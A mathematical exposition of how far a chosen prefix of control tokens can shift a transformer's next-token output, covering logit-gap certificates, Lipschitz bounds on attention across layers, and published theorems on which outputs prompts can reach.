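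A target that passes the check in one direction may fail it in another. If the model encodes positions, a token's score can also depend on its position in the prefix. The calculation must then cover every token at each of the k positions, and the best prefix may mix different tokens. If the model adds the position encoding to the token vector, a prefix also changes the imposed vectors by shifting the text to later positions, so y0 and g must be recalculated for each prefix length.

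## One-layer models, where the bound can rule out a next token

In a language model, the natural directions to check are the differences between tokens' output vectors. The model has an output vector w_v for every token v in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of w_v with the final vector r at the last position, and the result is that token's logit, its score as the next token. Under the deterministic rule, the highest logit wins, so token t beats token v exactly when

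(w_t − w_v) · r > 0

To prove that no prefix elicits t, we therefore have to rule out every output vector r that gives t the highest logit. These vectors form a region with flat sides, each marking where t ties with another token for the highest logit. The region is unbounded, because doubling r doubles every logit and leaves their order unchanged. If the Self-Attention Control Theorem excludes only one point in the region, a prefix might still produce another.

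The theorem also excludes a target if any of its m rows is unreachable. But in a one-layer model only the last row affects the next token, so an unreachable earlier row does not prevent the controller from producing the desired next token.

### From one head to a layer

The simplest complete model has a token table, one attention layer with a residual connection, and the output vectors. The causal mask hides nothing at the last position, so g and y0 are still sums over the whole text.

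Programs usually join the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this is the same as giving each head h its own block O_h of the matrix and adding up the results:

r = x + Σ_h y_h O_h

Here x is the last token's own vector, which the residual connection carries past the attention. A prefix can't alter x, so it can change r only through the heads. If r0 is the final vector without control tokens, the displacement bound for the layer is

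‖r − r0‖ ≤ B, with B = Σ_h p_h (σ_h M_u + ‖y0_h O_h‖)

where p_h is the largest possible control share in head h and σ_h is the largest singular value of the product W_v O_h for that head.

Adding the heads' bounds can overestimate the total shift, because each bound assumes the control tokens that work best for that head, while all the heads receive the same prefix and their changes may partly cancel. The best prefix is also harder to find with several heads. Repeating a single token is optimal with one head, but with two, a mixture can do better if one token works well in the first head and another in the second.

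Normalisation before the attention fixes M_u and M_x, so the controller can't raise either. A common version scales each vector to a length equal to the square root of the model's width. If any learned factor for each coordinate is moved into the weight matrices, M_u and M_x both equal that length. The residual connection carries x as it was before normalisation.

Rotary embeddings depend only on the distances between tokens, so a prefix that moves the whole text k places along leaves the text's internal scores, y0, g and x unchanged. The exception is the special start token that many models place before everything else. It counts as an imposed token, but the prefix comes between it and the text, so its score can change with k. If the model instead adds a position vector to each token, x, y0 and g all change with the prefix length, so we have to compute r0 from the shifted text without attention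 to the control tokens.

### The logit-gap certificate

Let "top" be the token with the highest logit when there are no control tokens. Its lead over t is the logit gap:

G = (w_top − w_t) · r0

A prefix changes r by at most B, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. So t cannot become the top choice if

G > ‖w_t − w_top‖ × B

Bhargava and colleagues note that steering the next token means steering the logits at the right-most token. They don't give a test of this kind, but it follows from the displacement bound.

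Work on image classifiers uses the same reasoning. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that a classifier keeps its answer if the leading class is ahead by at least √2 L‖ε‖, where ε is the change to the input and L is the Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of output change to input change. The √2 is the distance between two unit coordinate vectors, and in a language model ‖w_t − w_top‖ replaces it. A prefix adds whole tokens instead of slightly changing existing ones, so B replaces L‖ε‖. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a large margin doesn't indicate robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. Likewise, a model's confidence in its next token doesn't show that a prefix can't change that token.

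In the running example, let the text end in (0, 1) and let the output matrix be the identity, so the displacement bounds of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.43 for one, two and three control tokens still apply. Suppose w_t − w_top has length 4 and the gap is 1.5. One control token can reduce the gap by at most 0.72, two by at most 1.28 and three by at most 1.74, so the controller needs at least three.

The certificate shows that t stays behind the current top token, but a third token might still overtake both. Proving that the output can't change requires running the test for every other token in the vocabulary. To exclude t alone, it is enough to find one token that provably stays ahead of it. A good candidate is a token whose output vector is nearly the same as t's, because the difference vector is then short and the prefix can change the gap between their logits only slightly.

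### Which way the gap points

The certificate assumes that the prefix moves r straight along w_t − w_top, which it may be unable to do. Write d for this difference vector. By the mixing formula, a prefix with control share p closes

p (d · c − d · y0)

of the gap, where c is the average of the control tokens' values.

In the example, the residual connection adds (0, 1) to the head's output of (0, 0.5), so r0 is (0, 1.5). If d is (−3.87, −1), which has length 4, the gap is 1.5. The residual connection accounts for 1 of this and the attention for 0.5. Since c can't be longer than 1, d · c is at most 4, and the prefix closes at most 4.5p of the gap.

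| Control tokens | Most of the gap closed, from the distance bound | Most of the gap closed, using the direction of y0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 1.58 |

The sharper test rules out three control tokens, so the controller needs at least four. Four are enough, because four copies of a token at about (−0.97, −0.25) close 1.55.

If we reverse the first coordinate of d, the controller has to push right instead of left. The length of d, the gap and both columns of the table stay the same. But tokens with values pointing right have negative scores in this head, which neither test takes into account. The exact check for one direction shows that the controller now needs 25 tokens.

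### When no prefix is long enough

The residual connection makes it possible to rule out a next token for prefixes of every length. Without it, the whole gap would come from the attention output, and the certificate would fail once the prefix had as many tokens as the text, as the theorem does.

A prefix can at most take all the attention away from the text. It can't remove x. With M_u at least as large as M_x, t stays behind the top token for every prefix length if

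(w_top − w_t) · x > ‖w_t − w_top‖ × M_u × Σ_h σ_h

The left side is the part of the gap that comes directly from the last token. The right side is an upper bound on how much the heads can reduce it. The condition doesn't involve the rest of the text, so when it holds, no context can make t outscore the top token after that last token.

Elhage and colleagues call the route from x to the logits the direct path. It carries no information between tokens, so its contribution to the next-token prediction can depend only on the current token. They give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack".

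In the running example the condition never holds, because x and the longest available value both have length 1. The condition could hold if the output matrix halved every vector. A token with d = (0, −4) would then be 5 behind, and no prefix could reduce that gap by more than 3.

The condition is very hard to meet at realistic sizes. In a layer with 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and every σ_h equal to 1, the test can't exclude anything unless the norm of x exceeds 2,048. With score ceilings as high as those in the previous section, the certificate for a single token is hardly stronger than the one for an unlimited prefix. Calculating scores from the actual vocabulary avoids this. For each head, we can find the most that k copies of any one token contribute along d, then add the results. The sum is a valid limit even if the best prefix mixes tokens.

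### Certificates for trained models

Two groups have proved facts about the outputs of small trained transformers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer, one-head models without feed-forward blocks to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences proves its exact accuracy, but the researchers wanted shorter proofs.

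One of these proofs uses the same kind of argument that shows a repeated token is the best prefix for one head. If the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three distinct tokens, it must also be right on the original sequence. Checking only these simpler sequences proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, with roughly four million times less computation.

Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simple approximations and bound the errors. Gross and colleagues compared two ways of bounding the error for the direct path. A method based on differences within a row of the matrix, which correspond to differences between logits, guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3%, while using singular values alone guaranteed about 0.0003%. Both guarantees hold for the same models, so almost all of the gap comes from the bounding method. These models have only 32 dimensions, and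 the guarantees are for accuracy on the whole task rather than the effect of a prefix, but the comparison is still a good reason to calculate logit differences directly wherever possible.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give the closest existing result to the logit-gap certificate in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*. They call a model overwhelmed by a fixed string if no choice of free tokens, up to a given number, can change its next token. The free tokens come after the fixed string and before a fixed final token, but the final position can attend to all of them, as it can to a prefix.

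Their algorithm bounds the attention share of the free tokens with a formula of the same form as the bound on the control share, but it uses limits on the model's actual scores instead of largest singular values. It then bounds how far any logit can move. If that bound is less than half the gap between the two highest logits, the model is overwhelmed. The threshold is half the gap because the top logit might fall while the runner-up rises. Working with w_t − w_top accounts for both movements at once.

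Stambler and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer model of width 512 trained on news articles. The free tokens were the words of a 24-word passage from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*, in any order. With fixed strings of up to 500 tokens, the algorithm proved in some cases that no reordering of the passage could change the next token. The bound stayed roughly flat until the fixed string had about 180 tokens, then fell sharply, and did so again at around 350.

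In these experiments the controller could only reorder tokens, which gave it much less freedom than choosing any tokens. The restriction also simplified the proof, because the paper's normalisation uses averages over all the tokens. New free tokens could change those averages and so alter the vectors of the fixed tokens, while reordering leaves the averages unchanged. The usual normalisation handles each token separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

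A certificate for the next token doesn't automatically cover the one after it. When Stambler and colleagues had the model generate more tokens, the proof still held for the *Hamlet* passage with repeated or random fixed strings. With fixed strings from news articles, the bound rose after a few generated tokens and the proof failed.

### Feed-forward blocks and the final normalisation

The certificate as stated assumes one layer, no feed-forward block and no normalisation after the layer. The last assumption is often unnecessary, because a final normalisation that only rescales r multiplies every logit by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. We can fold learned factors for each coordinate into the output vectors and measure the gap before the rescaling. Some versions also add a constant vector after rescaling, which makes the order of the logits depend on the length of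 r too, so the certificate then needs limits on that length.

How the certificate must change to cover a feed-forward block depends on where the block gets its input. In the model that Stambler and colleagues tested, the block runs in parallel with the attention and takes the same input vector. With ordinary normalisation, its output at the last token would depend only on that token, so we could add this output to x and leave the rest of the certificate unchanged.

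In the more common design, the block reads the vector after the attention has changed it. We then need the block's Lipschitz constant L, including the normalisation in front of it. The residual connection passes on the original change and the block adds up to L times as much, so the limit becomes

‖w_t − w_top‖ × (1 + L) × B

For a block made of two matrices with a ReLU between them (which replaces negative numbers with zero), the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of each matrix's largest singular value. The normalisation needs a separate limit. It divides by the vector's length, which magnifies changes to short vectors, so we must also show that no permitted prefix can bring the vector too close to zero.

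If L is 1 in the running example and the gap is still 1.5, one control token can close the gap by at most 1.44, and two by at most 2.56. The certificate then proves only that the controller needs at least two tokens, rather than at least three. Once L exceeds about 1.09, the certificate can't rule out that a single control token is enough.

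## Carrying the bound through many layers

The theorem treats X0, y0 and g as known constants, but beyond the first layer all three depend on the prefix. Bhargava and colleagues write that analysing several layers with non-linear steps between them "is an open problem". They also ask whether the two parts of a single head's output, one from the control tokens and one from the imposed tokens, have counterparts in blocks with residual connections.

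The twenty-token example shows what goes wrong when we add a residual connection, rescale every vector to length 1 and apply the same head again. The text tokens attend to one another freely, as before. With no control tokens, the rescaled vectors equal the original ones, so in the second layer g is still 20 and y0 is still (0, 0.5).

When the control token (−1, 0) is placed in front, the first layer moves the text's vectors slightly to the left, so the (0, 1) tokens enter the second layer as (−0.08, 1.00) and the (0, −1) tokens as (−0.04, −1.00). This head computes keys from the first coordinate, so the text's keys are no longer zero. At a (0, 1) token, g rises from 20 to 21.5, and the weighted average of the text's own values moves from (0, 0.5) to (−0.07, 0.52). Neither change includes the control token's own contribution in this layer.

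The changes are small because the score ceiling α is only 1. If vectors have length M and each moves by at most δ, a score can change by up to 2αδ/M. In the head of width 4,096, where α is 362, moving every vector by 1% of its length could change a score by about 7 and g by a factor of up to 1,400.

### What the causal mask preserves

Under a causal mask, the control tokens never attend to the text because it comes after them. In every layer, their vectors depend only on the prompt, so one can compute their keys and values once and reuse them with any text.

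The mixing formula still holds in every layer, but the average over the text now uses vectors that the prefix has already shifted.

In the second layer, the controller also has less freedom than the theorem allows, because it chooses the control tokens' vectors only at the input and the first layer determines what they become. A bound derived as if the controller could choose these vectors afresh in each layer is still valid, since extra freedom can only enlarge the reachable set. Normalisation keeps the vectors' lengths within M_u.

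In a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, the control tokens also attend to the text, so their vectors after the first layer differ from one text to another.

### A recursion for the shift

Let δ be the largest distance by which the prefix has moved any imposed token's vector before it enters a layer. To find the largest possible shift after the layer, we can compare three runs of that layer:

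1. the unshifted text, without control tokens
2. the unshifted text, with control tokens
3. the shifted text, with control tokens

Going from the first run to the second adds a fresh shift of at most c. The displacement bound supplies c, using the g and y0 recorded in a run without a prefix. Going from the second run to the third passes on the inherited shift, multiplied by at most Λ, the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer including its residual connection. Adding the two gives

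δ_next ≤ Λδ + c

With one control token, the running example has c = 0.18 (0.1795 before rounding). If Λ is 10, the recursion gives a bound of 0.18 after one layer, 1.97 after two and 19.9 after three. The model rescales the vectors to length 1 before using them again, and two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so the bound is vacuous after three layers.

The actual shift is much smaller. After two passes through the head, the control token (−1, 0) has moved the vector at a (0, 1) token by 0.31.

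After L layers, the limit is

c × (1 + Λ + Λ² + … + Λ^(L−1))

Even if Λ were 1, this sum would exceed 2 at the twelfth layer. Over 32 layers it would reach 5.7 with Λ = 1, about 36 with Λ = 1.1 and about 2 × 10^30 with Λ = 10. For a deep model, then, Λ has to be small and c has to be very small.

The value of 0.18 also depends on every text token attending to all twenty. Under a causal mask, the first text token attends only to itself and the prefix, so g is 1 instead of 20 and the displacement bound is 1.46. In a one-layer model this wouldn't affect the next token, but in a deeper model, later tokens attend to the first one, so its shift affects their outputs too.

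The cruder bound from earlier, σ_v (M_u + M_x), limits this growth and holds even if the text's own vectors have moved. In the example it adds 2 for each layer after the first, which gives 0.18 + 2 + 2 = 4.18 after three layers instead of 19.9. Feed-forward blocks would need their own limits. The total now grows linearly with depth, but the bound still allows the prefix to reverse the output of every layer after the first. The bound could therefore rule out a next token only if the direct path gave the leading token a very large advantage.

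### How strongly attention reacts to its inputs

Without a limit on the input vectors, Λ can be infinite. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the input vectors can be arbitrarily long.

The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. This token gives every token the same score, so its output is the plain average. Moving it slightly away from zero makes the scores unequal, and the wider the other vectors are spread, the more the output moves. With three one-dimensional tokens at −s, 0 and s, and each score equal to the product of two tokens, a small movement of the middle token moves its output (2s² + 1)/3 times as far. This factor is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100.

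Kim and colleagues also designed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. It has a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs if each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. This guarantee does not apply to existing models that use dot products.

Limiting the lengths of the input vectors makes the constant finite for dot-product attention too. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2021) proved this and estimated the constant in *On the Regularity of Attention*. Huan and Yuan (2026) proved it for a block with masked attention and a feed-forward part in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*. Their constant depends on the text length, the dimensions and the limits on inputs and weights, but they give no explicit formula.

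Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that for n tokens of length at most R, the constant is at most C√n, where C depends on the weights and on R. The √n arises because they measure a change as the square root of the sum of all the tokens' squared shifts. If all n tokens attend mainly to one token, moving that token slightly moves all n outputs by about as much, so the combined change is about √n times as large.

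The growth with n can't continue forever, because one token can dominate n others only if its score exceeds theirs by roughly ln n, and limited vector lengths eventually prevent this. For very long texts, Castin and colleagues use a bound of the form C R² e^(CR²), where R is the maximum vector length, which doesn't depend on n. They also constructed inputs for which the Lipschitz constant grows exponentially in R², so no bound independent of n can be much better. Similar results hold with a causal mask.

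The dependence on R disappears when n is fixed and R is very large, except for a negligible set of inputs. With very long vectors, attention nearly always concentrates on a single token, and a small shift doesn't change which one. Kim and colleagues' zero vector is one of the exceptions.

### A constant that ignores the length of the text

The recursion measures the largest shift at any single token, so it doesn't need the √n. To calculate a suitable constant, suppose every vector has length at most M and each text vector moves by at most a small δ.

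- The values move by at most σ_v δ, and so does their average if the weights stay fixed.
- The scores change by at most 2αδ/M. This changes the weights and moves the average by at most that amount times the spread of the values, which is at most σ_v M.

Adding the two effects gives a Lipschitz constant for the head of at most

σ_v (1 + 2α)

The control tokens are the same in both runs, so including them doesn't raise the limit. The score ceiling is a multiplicative factor here but an exponent in the theorem.

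In the running example the constant is 3. Normalisation also magnifies changes to short vectors. After the first layer the shortest unshifted text vector has length 0.5, and the prefix cannot shorten it below 0.32, so normalisation magnifies a shift by at most 3.1. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1 for the residual connection gives Λ = 10.4 for the second layer, close to the 10 used above.

A third pass would be worse because normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant at zero. After two layers without a prefix, the residual connection and the attention outputs cancel exactly at the (0, −1) tokens, leaving a zero vector. Practical versions of normalisation add a small constant before dividing, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite but can leave it very large.

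A realistically sized head with a ceiling of 362 and σ_v = 1 has a limit of 725. If a layer has 32 such heads and the output matrix doesn't shrink their outputs, Λ is about 23,000. Passing the first layer's shift through 31 more layers would multiply the limit by about 10^135, even if normalisation and the feed-forward blocks didn't increase it further.

Normalisation usually makes M² equal to the model's width, so for fixed singular values, α grows in proportion to the width. Doubling the width without changing the head size roughly doubles each layer's constant and multiplies the bound across 31 layers by about two billion.

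### Training for a small constant

If ordinary training produces weights with enormous Lipschitz bounds, one could constrain the weights during training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for models with up to 145 million parameters.

After each training step, they limited the singular values of the weight matrices. One method, spectral normalisation, divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which shrinks all of them. Another, the spectral soft cap, approximates lowering only the singular values above a chosen maximum. Both worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum size, so a single step can't greatly enlarge a singular value.

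They also changed the architecture. An ordinary residual connection computes x + block(x), which doubles every shift even if the block merely copies its input. With N residual connections, Newhouse and colleagues instead used

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

Suppose each of 24 residual connections outputs 23/24 of its input plus 1/24 of its block's output. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, each connection's constant is at most 1 too, so stacking them does not amplify a shift. If every block has a constant of 10, the 24 connections together multiply a shift by at most about 2,100, compared with 11^24 for ordinary residual connections, which add the block's full output to its input.

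The model has no normalisation layers, and its attention scores are dot products divided by d_key instead of √d_key. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, its length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates, and take the largest shift over all tokens. For attention with this scaling, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most the larger of 1 and

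‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)

where the three norms are the largest sizes of any value, query and key. Like the constant calculated above, this doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The models learned to predict the next token in internet text:

| Maximum weight norm | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
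| 8 | spectral hard cap | 10^105 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| 8 | spectral soft cap | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 8 | spectral normalisation | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| 16 | spectral normalisation | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none | standard training | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the standard model required four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264. This bound amounts to an average factor of 10^11 for each of the 24 residual connections.

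Keeping the Lipschitz bound small probably hurts performance partly because it limits the attention scores. If queries and keys have RMS size at most 1 and the scores are divided by d_key, every score lies between −1 and 1. A token competing with 1,000 others can then get at most about 0.7% of the attention, however relevant it is. Larger queries and keys let a head concentrate its attention more but raise the Lipschitz bound.

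Newhouse and colleagues compute each bound by combining the worst cases of all the components. No single input need produce all of these at once, so the huge bounds don't show that the models are that sensitive. They say their model operates far from the worst case and that the bounds may be loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in any internal vector was 160 in the model with the 10^264 bound and 148,480 in the standard one.

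Small models did better. A transformer with three blocks and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text correctly. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues note that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 is too large to give a useful limit on the effect of changing a prompt. In this model each token's vector has RMS size at most 1, so replacing one token with another can move the input by 2, and the bound allows the output scores to move by 20. But a final scale of 8 already keeps the scores' RMS size to about 8, so any two outputs are at most about 16 apart. The Lipschitz bound is informative for changes to the input vectors that are small compared with replacing a token.

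For a prefix, the constant limits only the shift that later layers pass on. The recursion must still include c to account for what the control tokens add in each layer.

### Following the actual attention weights

Replacing Λ with the attention weights a model uses on a given text gives a much smaller estimate. Suppose for now that these weights stay fixed and only the values change. In an attention-only model without normalisation, a small change at token j affects token i through every path of attention from j to i. At each layer of a path, the change either stays at its token through the residual connection or moves to a later token. Each move multiplies it by the attention weight a_ij and by at most σ_v.

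As an example, take 1,000 tokens, two layers, σ_v = 1 and a causal mask, with each token spreading its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The sums over all paths to the last token are:

| Position of the changed token | Influence on the last token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 |
| 500 | 0.0027 |
| 999 | 0.0020 |

The last token gives every token the same attention weight, 0.001. The first token has more influence because every other token attends to it in the first layer, and the last token then attends to all of them. Control tokens come at the beginning, so they gain the most influence from these indirect paths.

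Strong attention to a start token placed before the prefix can reduce this influence, making the last token less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the text. Under a causal mask, the start token attends only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever follows. If every other token gives it 90% of its attention and spreads the remaining 10% as before, the influence of the first ordinary token falls from 0.0095 to 0.00027. This is because a single move through attention is ten times weaker, and a path with two moves is a hundred times weaker.

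These numbers leave out changes in the attention weights, which account for the 2α in the Lipschitz constant. Attention to the start token reduces that effect too. If one token holds 99% of the attention, the weighted average distance between the values and the head's output is at most 0.04σ_v M, rather than the general limit of σ_v M. For a small shift, changing scores then contribute at most 0.08ασ_v times the shift. With α at its ceiling of 362, this limit is still 29σ_v times the shift, so a head can react strongly despite its start token if its scores are sensitive enough.

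Castin and colleagues calculated the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on real text. This constant describes how much very small changes to a given input can affect the output. It grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, compared with √n in the worst case. For a text of 2,048 tokens, n^(1/4) is about 6.7 and √n is about 45.

However, for the same networks, they also constructed input vectors on which the constant grew like √n. Attention weights measured on ordinary text therefore can't support a guarantee against every prefix, because the prefix can change those weights. The controller would still have to produce such vectors from real tokens, and for any layer after the first, it would have to do so through the earlier layers.

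## Theorems about the reach of whole transformers

Some theorems treat a complete transformer as one function from inputs to outputs and prove what it can or cannot produce, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant for every layer. Most address a slightly different problem from placing control tokens before a fixed text. In some, the controller chooses the entire input. In others, one prefix has to work for many texts, or the proof builds a transformer specially for the purpose.

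### Counting the texts a model can generate

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, limit the number of texts that a model can produce from prompts of a given length. They call a text accessible if some prompt makes the model generate exactly that text when it always chooses its most probable next token. The prompt consists of m vectors with d coordinates each, which the controller may choose freely as long as no coordinate exceeds r in size. They assume that the layers keep all vectors within a bounded region, and that the model has a finite precision ε, so it can't distinguish two prompts in the same cell of a grid with spacing ε. The number of accessible texts is then at most

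(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

The proof bounds the number of texts by counting distinguishable prompts. A prompt has dm coordinates, each with at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, so there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. Each leads to one text, so there are at most that many texts. The count doesn't involve attention or the number of layers, so the bound is the same at any depth.

If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^n texts of length n. Some of them must be inaccessible once n exceeds Cm, where

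C = d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V

For Pythia-1B, a small open model, d is 2,048, V is 50,304 and r is about 66. With a precision of 2^−10, C is about 2,230 tokens per prompt vector. Each token beyond that threshold divides the upper bound on the accessible fraction by 50,304, so at most one text in 10^47 is accessible ten tokens past it.

Even with sampling, an inaccessible text never has more than a 50% chance of being the output. If it did, each of its tokens would have more than a 50% chance at its own step and would therefore be the top choice, which would make the text accessible.

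The theorem doesn't include a fixed text after the prompt, but its counting argument also works with one, because adding the same text after every prompt doesn't increase the number of prompts. The theorem doesn't identify which texts are inaccessible, and it can't exclude any single next token, because one prompt vector allows far more outputs than the vocabulary has tokens.

For real tokens, a much simpler counting argument gives a stronger bound. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^k prefixes of k tokens, so they lead to at most V^k different continuations. If V is 50,000, ten control tokens can produce at most one in 50,000 of all possible eleven-token continuations. This bound holds for any deterministic program, and it could still allow every sensible continuation, because nearly all eleven-token strings are gibberish.

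### How close the count comes to experiments

Meyer and colleagues tested the prediction with a procedure called cramming, which Kuratov and colleagues introduced in 2025. It freezes the model's weights and adjusts m prompt vectors by gradient descent, then checks whether the model generates a chosen text exactly. The texts were passages from books or random strings of tokens, with 20 for each combination of text length and prompt length.

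In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, success stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. With one to five prompt vectors, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. Book passages could be longer than random strings, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text without help from the prompt.

The published ratios between the theoretical and measured growth rates let us estimate how many tokens of book text each vector could hold. The second and last columns below come from that calculation.

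| Model | Upper limit, tokens per vector | Limit divided by measured rate | Same ratio after refinements | Measured rate, tokens per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 840 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 110 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,230 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 290 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1,000 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 70 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 80 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1,970 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 140 |
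| Gemma-3 270M | 510 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 45 |

The abstract's claim that the bound is tight to within a factor of 10 holds for three of the seven models with the basic formula and for five after the refinements. The refined figures take into account that a model's vectors fill only part of the available space and that some tokens win in much larger regions than others. They also assume that the regions for successive tokens are independent, so they are estimates rather than proven bounds.

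Part of the remaining gap may come from failed searches, so the measured rates are only lower bounds on what the vectors can do.

The theorem uses r to limit the prompt vectors, but Meyer and colleagues measured r on final-layer vectors produced by random strings of tokens, and an optimised prompt could contain larger numbers. This hardly changes the result, because C depends on r only through its logarithm. If a computer stores the prompt in 16-bit numbers, each coordinate has at most 65,536 possible values whatever r is, and C for Pythia-1B comes to about 2,100 instead of 2,230.

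### Prompts of any length

A second theorem by Meyer and colleagues limits the number of accessible texts for prompts of any length. It treats a prompt as a distribution of vectors and assumes that the model can't distinguish two distributions that are close enough. Very long prompts then provide no more distinguishable inputs than somewhat shorter ones.

The resulting limit is enormous. For Pythia-160M, the formula guarantees an inaccessible text only at lengths above 10^4,000 tokens.

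Meyer and colleagues illustrate this theorem with a copying test. They trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer strings. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to some length and then fell abruptly, which they take as evidence of a limit that no prompt can overcome. But the failures happened on strings that fit in the models' context windows, and the theorem's threshold is thousands of orders of magnitude longer, so something else must have caused them. A model that fails to copy a string may also still produce it from another prompt. Meyer and colleagues leave a numerical test of this second bound to future work.

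They also offer an alternative assumption, which they consider much weaker: for some number p, deleting or duplicating up to one in every p tokens of a prompt doesn't change the model's output. But this amounts to assuming that copying fails. The model would have to give the same output for a string of p tokens and for that string with one token deleted, so it couldn't copy both correctly.

### Which components can produce every output

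A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. In control theory terms, its reachable set is the whole space. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a transformer is surjective if it normalises vectors before each block and has residual connections, as most current language models do. Their controller chooses the input vector at every position, and the target specifies an output vector at every position.

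The proof for one block is short. The block computes

g(x) = x + f(norm(x))

where f is attention or a feed-forward network. To reach a target y, we need an x that satisfies

x = y − f(norm(x))

Normalised vectors have limited length, so the length of f(norm(x)) is at most some number M. The right-hand side is therefore within M of y, so as a function of x it maps a sufficiently large ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function from a ball to itself maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the input we need.

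For a stack of layers, we start with the desired final output and find an input to the last layer that produces it. That input becomes the target for the layer before, and repeating this gives an input for the whole model. The argument works for any weights, trained or random, however large the Lipschitz constant is.

The residual connection and the normalisation are essential. Jiang and Haghtalab obtained different results for other components:

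- Softmax attention alone can't produce every output for some weights, and these weights are not rare exceptions. A long vector can give itself a very negative score, so its attention weight shrinks much faster than its value grows. The output at the second position then stays bounded whenever the output at the first does.
- A feed-forward network with two layers and no residual connection has the same limitation. With the ReLU function, if all the weights leading to an output coordinate are positive, that coordinate can never fall below a constant.
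- Retention, a form of attention without the softmax, can produce almost every output for almost all weights. The exceptions have zero volume.
- Normalisation after the residual connection gives every output the same length before learned adjustments, so it can't reach the whole space. For one type of feed-forward network, almost all weights still allow it to reach every output of the permitted kind.

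Even when prompts can reach every final vector, some tokens may be impossible to produce. If a token's output vector is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, none of them identical to it, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. It therefore can't exceed all of them, so no prompt can make that token the sole top choice.

Jiang and Haghtalab also tested GPT-2, using gradient descent to find input vectors that made the output at each position decode to a chosen word. This worked for 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which the model couldn't have seen in training, and for 25 strings of random words. The longest string had 50 words. But every word had its own freely chosen input vector, and the model didn't generate any of the words from its own earlier output. The test therefore shows what a trained model's layers can output from arbitrary vectors, not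 what a typed prompt can elicit.

### Why fixing the text changes the result

This proof doesn't apply when a controller can choose only a prefix, because it relies on changing the vector at the position whose output is being steered. At the last token of a fixed text, that vector is x, and the residual connections carry x through every layer.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove a bound that makes this precise. Since each block reads only normalised vectors, it can add only a limited amount to the vector passing through it. Adding these limits over all the blocks gives a constant B_total, which depends on the weights but not on the input or its length. At every position,

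‖final vector − x‖ ≤ B_total

The inequality implies that the model can't generate every pair of output vectors. In this setting, the model reads a prompt, produces an output vector b1, adds b1 to the end of its input and produces a second vector b2. The input at the second step is b1, so b2 can't be further than B_total from b1, whatever the prompt or weights.

The same inequality answers the question about prefixes, although Jiang and Haghtalab don't apply it that way. If the text is fixed and its last vector is x, no prefix can move the final vector further than B_total from x. The map from prefixes to final vectors is therefore never surjective. Token t also stays behind token v for every prefix if

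(w_v − w_t) · x > ‖w_v − w_t‖ × B_total

This result extends the earlier one-layer condition, which covers prefixes of every length, to a complete model, including its feed-forward blocks. It assumes that the prefix doesn't change x itself, as in models with rotary position embeddings.

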